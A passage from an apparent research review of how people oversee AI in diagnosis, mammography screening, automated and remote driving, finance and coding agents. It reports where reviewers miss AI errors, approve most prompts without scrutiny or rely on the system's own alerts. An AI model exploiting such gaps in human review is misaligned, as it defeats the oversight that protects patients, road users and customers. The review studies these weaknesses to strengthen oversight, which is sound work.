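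Other experiments show that the second effect is real. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study in which wrong AI advice pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals below their baseline. Another review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger fall among 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of images rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists could see the original images, so they had the evidence they needed to reject the wrong suggestions. But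 they might have deferred to a respected colleague in the same way.

A study of skin specialists gives the objection some support. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. In the 48 cases where the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 31 times.

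When the AI was wrong, whether doctors kept their own answer depended heavily on the sources. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. Chanda and colleagues call this discriminating reliance, as opposed to indiscriminate deference. People weighing evidence should behave roughly this way when some of it is misleading. However, the numbers are small, and the doctors rated the sources after seeing the AI's answer, so some may have found a source convincing because the answer had already persuaded them.

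There is also evidence that doctors' reliance on AI advice depends on how it is presented, as well as on its content. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw it without an explanation gave the same wrong diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying text was accurate. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning did so in 30% of cases. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses matched the AI's wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so part of the gap may come from the cases themselves. The order in which doctors see the advice may also matter. Columbia DBMI's *The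 Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view.

The objection is therefore a valid criticism of the name that Qazi and colleagues gave their result, but the result is no less worrying. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch an AI's errors will miss some of them whatever the psychological cause. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. If doctors trust machines too much, a reminder that the machine is fallible might help, but if plausible wrong information misleads them whatever its source, they need a way to tell which statements are wrong.

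#### Warning doctors about doubtful advice

The same group tested both remedies at once in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 doctors trained in AI use six written cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the suggestions contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors saw only the suggestions. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light rating for each suggestion.

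According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, a website that lists clinical trials, three language models from different companies were each to give a confidence score for the suggestion. The light would be red if the average score was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if all three scores were 100%, and orange otherwise.

Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small or about as large as the harm in the 2025 trial. The score covers flawed and sound cases together, so doctors may have rejected more bad advice, accepted more good advice or both. They also received both warnings together, so the trial cannot separate the warnings' effects. The reminder of the AI's general accuracy requires almost no resources, while the traffic light requires three more models to assess every suggestion.

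The traffic light may find real errors harder to detect than planted ones. The researchers planted errors by altering ChatGPT's suggestions. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, another model may well make the same one and give it a green light. One of the three checking models was GPT-5.1 itself. A hospital that wanted to use such a system would need to test it on errors its own AI had made.

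#### Doctor and AI against AI alone

Planted errors help researchers study how doctors handle bad advice, but they make the AI worse than usual. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises three randomised trials without this drawback. In the first, by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second, also by Goh and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In the third, Everett and colleagues compared doctors who saw the AI's opinion first with doctors who saw it second. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, but the collaboration again showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

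These results resemble what Vaccaro and colleagues found across many kinds of task. They give hospitals a reason to offer doctors the tool, but they do not show that a doctor's review improves on the AI's own answers.

### Approving a plan after the AI has interviewed the patient

The doctors in those trials could read the whole case themselves. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Google researchers Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a workflow in which the AI also gathers the facts. They built a restricted version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), an AI system that holds diagnostic conversations with patients. This version, called guardrailed AMIE, is not allowed to tell patients what is wrong with them or what they should do.

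AMIE interviews the patient by text. It first takes a general history, then forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions to distinguish between them. Finally, it summarises what the patient has told it and asks for corrections. A separate AI agent checks each message for individual medical advice before the patient sees it, and rewrites the message if necessary. If a patient asks whether their symptoms could mean cancer, for example, AMIE acknowledges the worry but declines to discuss specific possibilities.

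After the interview, AMIE writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care doctor reviews both alongside the full transcript and can edit any part of them, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. This is prior review, but the doctor can do it hours later because the patient is not waiting. Vedadi and colleagues contrast it with Mo, a medical chatbot whose supervising doctors must rate every reply within 15 minutes.

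#### How the trial worked

Actors played patients in 60 invented scenarios, and repeated each one with AMIE and with two groups of clinicians. One group was 20 primary care doctors early in their careers, and the other was ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants, who in the United States often diagnose and treat patients under a doctor's supervision. Under the same rules as AMIE, the clinicians took the history, gave no individual advice, and wrote a note and a draft message. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing whether a person or the AI had conducted the interview. Independent doctors rated the results.

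| Measure | AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Important warning signs covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Overall quality rated favourably after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Patient message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
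| Reviewing doctor's decision rated appropriate | 50.0% | 40.0% | 28.3% |
| Edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

AMIE did better than both groups on most measures. Raters found no conversation in which it definitely gave individual advice, although some of its remarks were borderline, such as suggesting a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. Each conversation had one rater, and the judgement is hard. Three people who labelled earlier AMIE conversations for the same purpose agreed only 80% of the time.

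#### What the reviewing doctors added

The last three rows of the table matter most for oversight. Reviewing doctors accepted 93.3% of AMIE's messages, but the independent raters considered only half of the doctors' decisions appropriate. In 43.3% of AMIE's cases, the raters thought the doctor had not edited the message properly. In the remaining 6.7%, they thought there was not enough information to send a message.

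Across all three groups, the reviewers reported clinically significant reasons to edit about 40% of the sections they read. They often added tests or advised more urgent care, and they removed facts that AMIE had made up or reproduced incorrectly. Yet of the 60 diagnoses that came from AMIE, their edits improved four and made 13 worse. In terms of the review condition, these doctors introduced more errors than they corrected. Their work could still be worthwhile if the four errors they corrected were much more serious than the 13 they introduced, or if the added safety advice prevented harm that the diagnostic ratings did not capture. Edits helped more when a clinician had written the note. Vedadi and colleagues point out that this may be partly because weaker first drafts leave more room for improvement.

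Reviewers also depended on the questions AMIE had asked. Its questions covered 64.2% of the warning signs that the scenarios' designers considered important. No good clinician would ask about all of them, but if AMIE left out the crucial question, the transcript would not contain the answer. The reviewer would have to think of the question and arrange another consultation to ask it. In interviews after the trial, reviewing doctors said the system gave them too few ways to contact the patient directly.

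The workflow's effect on doctors' time is uncertain. Reviewing one of AMIE's cases took about 40% less time than a full text consultation by a primary care doctor, but this figure comes from a non-randomised comparison with an earlier study. Within the trial, doctors took slightly longer to review AMIE's cases than the clinicians' cases, probably because AMIE wrote longer notes. They also found reviewing tiring.

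#### The limits of actors and scripts

Actors played the patients from scripts with known diagnoses, which made accuracy easy to score. Real patients may forget symptoms, describe them badly or have two illnesses at once, and their condition may change while the case waits for review. The consultations were entirely in text, so nobody could examine a patient or notice that they looked ill. The trial measured doctors' opinions of the care and agreement with the scripts. It could not measure whether patients got better, because no scenario had a medical outcome.

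The comparison also favoured the AI. The researchers designed the workflow for AMIE, and the clinicians had no special training in it. Doctors normally discuss possible diagnoses as they take a history, but the rules forbade this. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show that AMIE would outperform the same clinicians working in their usual way. They also suggest that reviewers might do better with training. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

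### Letting the AI decide how many radiologists look

MASAI, a much larger trial with real patients, took place in Sweden's national breast screening programme. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, because one can miss a cancer that the other sees. Most women who attend are healthy, so much of this work is confirming that images are normal. In MASAI, an AI system decided which images needed a second reader.

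Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. At least one radiologist read every examination, and only a score of 10 triggered a reading by a second. Radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 to 10 the system also marked suspicious areas on the image.

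According to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. With selective review, every 100 women therefore needed roughly 110 readings instead of 200, or 45% fewer. This agrees with the 44% reduction in reading workload that the trial team reported in its interim results in 2023.

#### Did the AI group miss fewer cancers?

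The main concern in screening programmes is interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled examination. They are often aggressive, and some were visible on the earlier image. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed the women for two years to count these cancers.

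Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, counting all cancers found at screening or in the following two years. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a difference this large (p = 0.031). In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly received the all-clear, so the improvement did not come from calling back more healthy women.

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 women) and 1.76 in the standard group (93 women). The AI group's rate was 12% lower, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.41), and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to treat AI-supported reading as no worse than standard reading if they could rule out an increase of 20%, which they narrowly did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography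 screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) states that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, which is more than the trial established. The trial supports the conclusion that radiologists did much less reading without a large increase in missed cancers.

Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The groups were randomly assigned and almost the same size, so they probably began with similar numbers of cancers. The standard group must therefore have had many cancers like the extra ones AI helped to find, but these did not lead to a diagnosis within two years. Later screening may find some of them at a more dangerous stage, in which case finding such cancers early was valuable. Others may grow so slowly that they would never harm the woman, and treating those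 does her no good. Later screening rounds should help to show how many there are of each kind.

#### Which part of the system helped?

In this trial, the AI chose the number of readers and marked suspicious areas. The trial compared the two functions together with standard reading, so it cannot show how much each contributed. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of screening studies, describes a Korean study in which a single radiologist normally reads each image. AI support increased detection there from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women without a significant change in how many were called back. The AI could not have done this by choosing the number of readers, so at least some of the benefit in Sweden may also have come from the markings.

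The study by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that radiologists may examine an image less carefully when they see a low score. In Sweden, any cancers missed for that reason would have counted against the AI group if they surfaced within two years, yet that group still did at least about as well as the other. Both studies can be right, because Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong after building up trust, whereas the Swedish radiologists worked with a tested system at its natural error rate. The Swedish trial did not measure whether years of reading with AI would erode radiologists' skill.

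The trial also did not test removing people. Gommers told ecancer that the findings do not support replacing professionals, because AI-supported screening still required at least one radiologist. Another trial in the same review, ScreenTrustCAD, compared AI alone with two radiologists, and AI alone was no worse at detecting cancer by the trial's standard. A screening programme considering AI alone would also have to decide who is responsible for a missed cancer and who would notice if the AI began to fail on images from a new machine.

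### What each position lets the clinician correct

The three arrangements give reviewers different evidence and different chances to use it.

| | Doctor checks advice | Doctor approves after AI interview | AI sets number of readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main trial | ChatGPT with planted errors, 2025 | Guardrailed AMIE, 2025 | Swedish mammography trial, 2021–2026 |
| Cases | Six written cases | 60 scenarios with actors | About 106,000 women |
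| What the reviewer sees | The full written case and, if wanted, the AI's suggestion | The AI's interview, note and draft message | The original images, a risk score and some markings |
| Comparison | The same AI without planted errors | Clinicians under the same rules | Two radiologists without AI |
| Main result | Scores 14 points lower with errors | Higher quality than the clinicians, but edits rarely improved the diagnosis | More cancers detected with 44% less reading |
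| Error that is hard to catch | A plausible but false suggestion | A question the AI never asked | A cancer that one reader misses in a low-risk image |

Radiologists in the Swedish mammography workflow can find a cancer that the AI overlooked because they look at the same image. Doctors who approve AMIE's plans lack this advantage, since their only information about a patient comes from the questions AMIE asked. In the lending experiments, people also added most when they had information that the model lacked. A clinic using a system like AMIE could give its reviewers some independent evidence by letting them message the patient, or by having a nurse take a short separate history in a random sample of cases.

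The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study were misled even though they had the original evidence, so access to it is not enough. The accuracy of the AI and the mix of cases also matter. Mammography is unusually well suited to triage because the task is narrow, cancer is rare and researchers can count the missed cases two years later. In general practice, it is seldom this clear afterwards who was wrong.

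### Written cases, actors and patients

Only the screening trials tested these arrangements on patients. The two Qazi trials and the studies by Chanda et al. and Spitzer et al. used written cases or exam questions, some with images. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on language models and diagnosis comes from static written cases or structured tasks. The AMIE trial used live conversations, which are closer to practice, but none of its participants were ill.

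With written cases, researchers can give every doctor the same patient, plant an error without hurting anyone and know the right answer. Such cases can show that a doctor can overlook a certain kind of mistake, but they are a poor way to estimate how often this happens in a clinic, where the AI may be wrong in one case out of 50 instead of one in two. A doctor who sees so many bad suggestions in an hour might become suspicious and do better than usual.

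Trials with patients avoid these problems but take years. The Swedish researchers enrolled their first participant in April 2021 and published the full results in January 2026. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions had already started to introduce AI-supported reading by then. A hospital that waits for such a trial will usually be buying a newer system than the one tested, so it would also need to keep checking results after installation.

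## Experiments with drivers and remote vehicle operators

A driver who takes over from an automated car has to judge a scene that changes every second, whereas a radiologist can study a still image for as long as necessary. The driver must notice the alert, look up, work out where the other vehicles are, choose between braking and steering, and get their hands and feet back to the controls. Long periods of passive monitoring also cause fatigue, which makes it harder to regain awareness of the scene, as Liang, Calvert and van Lint explain in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2026), a review of 100 articles.

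The driver's duties while the automation is on depend on the car. With partial automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers and brakes but the driver must watch the road throughout. With conditional automation, the driver may read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request. A driverless taxi has no one on board to take over, so any human help comes from remote staff.

### How long a takeover takes

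Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. They measured take-over time from the alert, or the first sign of danger, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

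Much of this variation came from how much time drivers had. In one experiment, participants braked 0.87 seconds after a red stop sign appeared. In another, they had a 60-second countdown and took nearly 20 seconds to take over. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seats first, so a slow takeover is not necessarily a bad one. A fast takeover can be dangerous if the driver brakes or swerves too hard.

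Holding a phone or another device added an average of 1.33 seconds to response times. In a few studies, people responded 1.41 seconds faster to an alert with sound than to a purely visual one.

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car travels 90 metres during a 3-second takeover, before the driver responds. Braking hard to a stop on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, takes another 56 metres. If the driver is holding a phone, the extra 1.33 seconds adds 40 metres.

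Real takeovers may be slower than these averages. Participants responded about one second faster on their second takeover, and most studies tested each person repeatedly. Someone who has to take over once in six months gets no such practice. The averages also left out people who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes depend on the slowest responses, so an average cannot show how much warning is safe.

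### How much warning drivers need

In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) tested 57 people in a simulator. The car drove itself at 100 km/h while participants did a memory task. Seven seconds before the car would have reached a crash ahead, it beeped three times and displayed a request to take over. The driver had to change lanes and pass the crash. Each participant did this nine times, with different combinations of traffic and memory task difficulty.

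Nobody crashed, but seven seconds worked better in some situations than in others. In heavier traffic, drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. A harder memory task also brought them closer to a collision, but did not significantly change how they braked or steered. *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* notes that laboratory tasks like this one may not reflect what people do in real cars, such as browsing social media.

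Drivers did best when they had five or six seconds left after taking control. Liang and colleagues suggest that cars should predict how long a driver will need and add a margin of about five or six seconds. But every warning in the experiment lasted seven seconds, so the drivers with five or six seconds left were those who had responded within one or two seconds. They may have been more alert or more skilled, and a slow driver might not do as well with the same margin.

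Drivers also said how much warning they would have liked. By the researchers' formula, someone who takes three seconds to respond would want about 8.7 seconds of warning in total. To give that much warning at 30 metres per second, the car would have to detect the problem about 260 metres ahead.

Studies reviewed by Liang and colleagues (2026) recommend warning drivers 5 to 15 seconds before they need to take over, depending on the situation. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm, so a longer warning is not always better. Liang and colleagues also note that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

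### Alerts that keep drivers watching

Partial automation relies on the driver to notice danger even if the car gives no warning. *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior* found that people using partial automation for the first time paid more attention to the road than when they drove themselves. After six to eight weeks, they paid significantly less attention while using it on a simple stretch of motorway than they had at first, a change that an experiment lasting one afternoon would miss.

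Carmakers use reminders to keep drivers attentive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, observed 14 drivers for a month as they got used to Autopilot. The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings in just over 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles, according to Electronics360. About half the warnings came while the driver had a hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to register.

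Drivers learned to respond to the reminders faster, so fewer warnings escalated. But IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that they also took their hands off the wheel again sooner after an alert stopped, so a quick response to a reminder doesn't show that the driver is watching the road.

Asking drivers about the road may work better, but only if they have little reason to do something else. NC State's *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer* (2025) describes two experiments with questions about driving. The questions improved monitoring and takeovers when participants could choose whether to do other things, but had little effect when they could earn money by solving difficult anagrams.

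### Driving through a video link

A remote driver, who steers and brakes from a control room, also has to cope with a delay in the link. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports delays on a real wireless network of about 0.1 seconds from the operator to the vehicle and 0.3 seconds in the other direction. At 30 metres per second, the vehicle travels about 12 metres during the combined 0.4-second delay, even if the operator reacts instantly.

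Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, had 25 people drive a simulated car remotely past roadworks, pedestrians and rolling obstacles. The equipment took about 0.4 seconds to show the result of a steering movement on screen. The researchers added 0.1 or 0.3 seconds of delay and varied the video quality.

Participants corrected their steering more often with the longer delay. Their crash rate was 2.29 times as high, but crashes were rare and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.69 to 7.55, so the experiment cannot show whether the longer delay increased crashes. The researchers also report a strong effect on heart rate, but they list both a faster heartbeat and longer gaps between beats, which are hard to reconcile.

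Participants averaged only about 23 km/h, so the vehicle travelled less than five metres even during a total delay of 0.7 seconds. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Neumeier and others in which an extra 0.3 seconds of delay clearly impaired driving in complex tasks but was often tolerable in simple or slow ones. Earlier research cited in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) indicates that remote drivers also cope better with a small, steady delay than with one that keeps changing.

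Some remote drivers adjust to a delay without knowing about it. In *Operating in the Unknown*, 18 people drove a real vehicle remotely around a test track while the researchers secretly varied the delay. These drivers adapted as much as participants who knew about the delay. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) examined 183 occasions on the streets of Las Vegas when a safety driver in the car stepped in because of the remote driver's performance. Remote drivers can therefore need oversight themselves, though the count doesn't show how often.

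### Joining a scene halfway through

A remote operator who has just answered a call has to work out from video what someone who has been driving for ten minutes already knows, such as that a cyclist is behind the van. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that remote operators have to build a mental model of the scene, including what could happen next. They showed ten people videos of driving and, when each video stopped, asked them to describe the scene and what could happen next. The study catalogued what people noticed but did not test their decisions.

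Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers' reaction time* (2024) describes a study with a real automated lorry. When remote drivers had been reading instead of monitoring the vehicle, they reacted an average of 5.3 seconds later and took 4.2 seconds longer to decide whether the lorry should go. Operators who take calls from many vehicles may face a similar delay, since they cannot watch all of them at once.

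### One person watching several vehicles

In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), 24 people watched three, five, seven or nine simulated cars on a large screen for 15 minutes at a time. They had to spot cars that were stuck and pass them to another operator. Participants understood the situation best with five cars and monitored best with five to seven. With three, they tended to call for help unnecessarily.

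The results for nine cars are less clear. The paper reports that people could handle temporary surges to nine without a significant loss of performance, but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) says that performance "dropped considerably". With only 24 participants, even a considerable drop may not be statistically significant, so nine may still be too many. The average response took 13 seconds.

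These numbers are not a general staffing limit. Each car presented a situation designed to prompt a call about once every ten minutes, so someone watching nine cars faced nearly one a minute. If cars needed help less often, one person could probably cover more of them, but might also become bored. Some companies propose that one operator supervise more than 30 vehicles, according to *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*. Participants didn't solve the problems they found, and doing so would require more staff.

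#### What the monitors could see

Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, analysed the same experiment to see what prompted people to call for help. The longer a car stood still, the more likely they were to intervene, whether or not it needed help. More than half of the unnecessary calls came while passengers were getting in or out. Participants had only a forward-facing camera view, so they couldn't tell whether a passenger was still loading luggage or the car had broken down. Some suggested adding a camera inside the car.

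The display normally turned amber when a car had been stationary for ten seconds. The researchers expected participants to miss more problems without this alert, and sometimes left it out to test this. Participants instead intervened significantly more often when the alert was missing, both when a car needed help and when it didn't. Bogg and Birrell suggest that the alert reassured participants that the car was aware of its situation. Another explanation is that participants had learned to expect the amber signal and took its absence to mean a fault.

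Participants also relied heavily on the car's messages. They helped 92% of the time when a car requested help and left it alone 94% of the time when it didn't. Most of these decisions may have been right, since most stops needed no help. But a monitor who mainly follows the car's messages will be a weak safeguard when the car fails to detect a problem.

### Which decisions can wait for a person

The table shows how far a vehicle travels during three of the delays above, calculated as its speed multiplied by the delay.

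| Delay | At 30 metres per second | At 10 metres per second | Standing still |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Link delay in both directions, 0.4 seconds | 12 metres | 4 metres | 0 metres |
| Driver takeover, 3 seconds | 90 metres | 30 metres | 0 metres |
| Average response when monitoring several cars, 13 seconds | 390 metres | 130 metres | 0 metres |

A driverless vehicle must make emergency braking decisions by itself. Even at 10 metres per second, a typical city speed, it could travel 130 metres before someone watching several cars responded. A better video link would barely help, because most of the delay comes from the person.

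An automated car can usually wait for a person to decide whether it should pass a blocked lane, as with the robotaxi stopped at traffic cones. A car stopped behind a parked lorry stays where it is while a remote operator decides whether it may cross the centre line.

Once the car moves, the view on which the operator based their approval is out of date. If a cyclist appears from behind the lorry, the car must stop without requesting approval again. The operator can decide whether to attempt the manoeuvre, but the car must keep checking whether it is safe to continue. Waymo's software similarly treats a remote worker's reply as advice that it can reject.

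A remotely driven vehicle must also be able to operate without its remote driver if the connection fails, and stopping immediately may not be safe. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) simulated a vehicle that lost its connection and braked to a stop in front of a human driver. When the driver behind took 2.5 seconds to react, as many as 86% of the simulated cases ended in a rear-end collision. The researchers had selected the traffic situations in advance, so this figure is not an estimate of how often such collisions would happen on real roads. Gentler braking reduced the figure to 37%, but a vehicle that takes longer to stop may hit something in front of it. Engineers have to decide how to balance these risks before the vehicle sets out, because a remote driver cannot intervene once the connection is lost.

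## Surveys and operating records of deployed systems

Researchers have to rely on surveys and operating records to learn how organisations oversee AI in ordinary work, because in experiments they choose the cases, errors and working hours themselves. Surveys and operating records cover real customers over months or years, but companies decide what to count and often what to publish.

### How many financial firms use agents

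The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (2026) surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026 for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*. It found that 52% were using or testing AI agents, with 29% running pilots and 23% further along. Reuters quoted these figures alongside the FSB's draft practices in June 2026, in *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. More than a third of the firms had 50 employees or fewer. All the firms volunteered to take part, so the sample probably overrepresents firms interested in AI.

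The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published their latest survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, in October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed agents, but only 46% had agents that could carry out actions within set rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. About two firms (2%) had agents that could start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time.

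The most common agents helped staff write code or do office work. Only 16% of firms used agents to communicate automatically with customers. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for any one of the most sensitive tasks, such as making payments, executing trades or approving outcomes for customers. A bank whose programmers use a coding agent therefore counts towards the 80%, even if none of its agents handle customers' money.

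Neither survey shows how many decisions are made without a person. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) came closer by counting uses of AI instead of firms. The Stack reports that 2% of those uses involved fully autonomous decisions and another 55% involved some automated decision-making. But each use counts once, whether it automates a million loan decisions or the sorting of a bank's post. The 2% from 2024 is a share of uses and the 2% from 2026 is a share of firms, so the matching figures do not show that the level of autonomy has stayed the same.

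In the 2026 UK survey, 94% of firms had company-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews. In the Cambridge survey, about two-thirds of firms were not monitoring their AI for bias. Regulators were more likely than firms to place the main responsibility for mistakes on the financial institution (38% versus 18%), while firms more often preferred to decide case by case.

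All these answers are self-reported. An executive may tick "human approval" whether staff review the AI's decisions carefully or approve them with little scrutiny, and may not know which happens.

### What people who oversee agents say they do

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 software developers how they oversee coding agents. The developers were not reviewing loans or treatments, but most used agents daily and had many years of programming experience, so they should be better than most people at spotting an agent's mistakes.

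The developers began overseeing the agent before it started work. They set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete, then agreed on a plan with it and split the job into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent at work, and some noticed trouble only because a run was taking unusually long. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed, and one developer had to stop, rewrite the instructions and start again.

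Interviewees talked most about reviewing the finished work and described several shortcuts. Many judged the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They trusted code that passed its tests, skimmed summaries of the changes, and deferred to the agent on subjects they did not know. One released a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another ran the same request through two agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed, which is a weak check if the two often make the same errors.

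Asking the agent to fix a mistake created more work, because the agent might have changed something else and the developer had to review everything again. Some developers were still thorough when others depended on the result. One read and approved every line of code for shared systems, because colleagues would expect them to know exactly how the code worked. Developers were much more relaxed about prototypes.

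Some of these habits would be riskier in a bank. An underwriter can't test a loan refusal the way a developer can test whether a program works. The developers could also skip live monitoring partly because they gave agents small tasks, and a whole loan application is a larger one.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025. The researchers and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft. The study shows that experienced people use these shortcuts, but it does not show how often they use them or how many errors get through as a result.

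### Records of approvals and interruptions

Usage logs can show what people do without relying on their memory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports such data for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent take every action without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users who had completed about 750 sessions.

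Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn is the work the agent does between user messages. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action (prior review) to stepping in when something looks wrong (live monitoring).

This may be a sensible use of their attention, but the logs do not show whether the interruptions came in time or corrected anything. A user may interrupt just to add a request. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, since those who had bad experiences may have stopped using the product.

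In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users who kept the approval prompts approved 93% of them. Like a lender's override rate, this figure could reflect either sound proposals or inattentive users. Companies whose agents make payments or book health care could learn more by recording how long each prompt was open, whether the user looked at the details and whether they later reversed the action.

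### A lender that brought loan officers back

Operating records are most informative when they include outcomes. Chen and colleagues obtained such records from a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small-business owners. Loan officers made its lending decisions from 2016 to 2020. An AI model then decided every application alone until mid-2023. At that point the company hired new loan officers to make the final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation.

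The company brought people back into lending decisions because it wanted to lend more. Regulators had capped interest rates, so the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk, and its model was rejecting too many applicants for the business to grow.

In the new workflow, the AI analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to approve the loan, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then meets online with the applicant and the employee who took the application, typically for about 30 minutes. The officer can therefore learn information that the AI did not have. In the lending experiments, people were most useful when they had such information.

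Chen and colleagues studied about 18,500 loans that officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers approved larger loans than the AI recommended (162,000 yuan rather than 127,000), at lower interest rates (14.5% rather than 18.2%) and with longer terms (25 months rather than 17).

The officers' decisions earned an average of 0.5 percentage points less, as a share of the amount lent, than the researchers estimated the AI's terms would have earned. The officers did better on 52% of the loans, but a small number of very bad results pulled down their average. After the researchers limited the most extreme values, the officers' worst result was still 27 points below the AI's, while their best was 11 points above it.

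These figures do not show that the company would have earned more without its loan officers. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans, so it would not have made them if it had been deciding alone. Chen and colleagues still credited the AI with the profit those loans would have made on the terms it suggested. The company could have lent the money to others, but it had brought in loan officers because the AI was refusing so many people.

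The estimate also assumes that borrowers would have accepted the AI's higher interest rates and repaid equally well. The data exclude applicants whom officers refused, so any good borrowers the officers turned away do not count against them.

The study is more useful for comparing when officers helped and when they did harm. The table shows how much more or less they contributed to profit in each case than on other loans, in percentage points of the amount lent.

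| Circumstance | Difference in officers' contribution |
| --- | --- |
| Notes mention support from the borrower's family | +0.9 |
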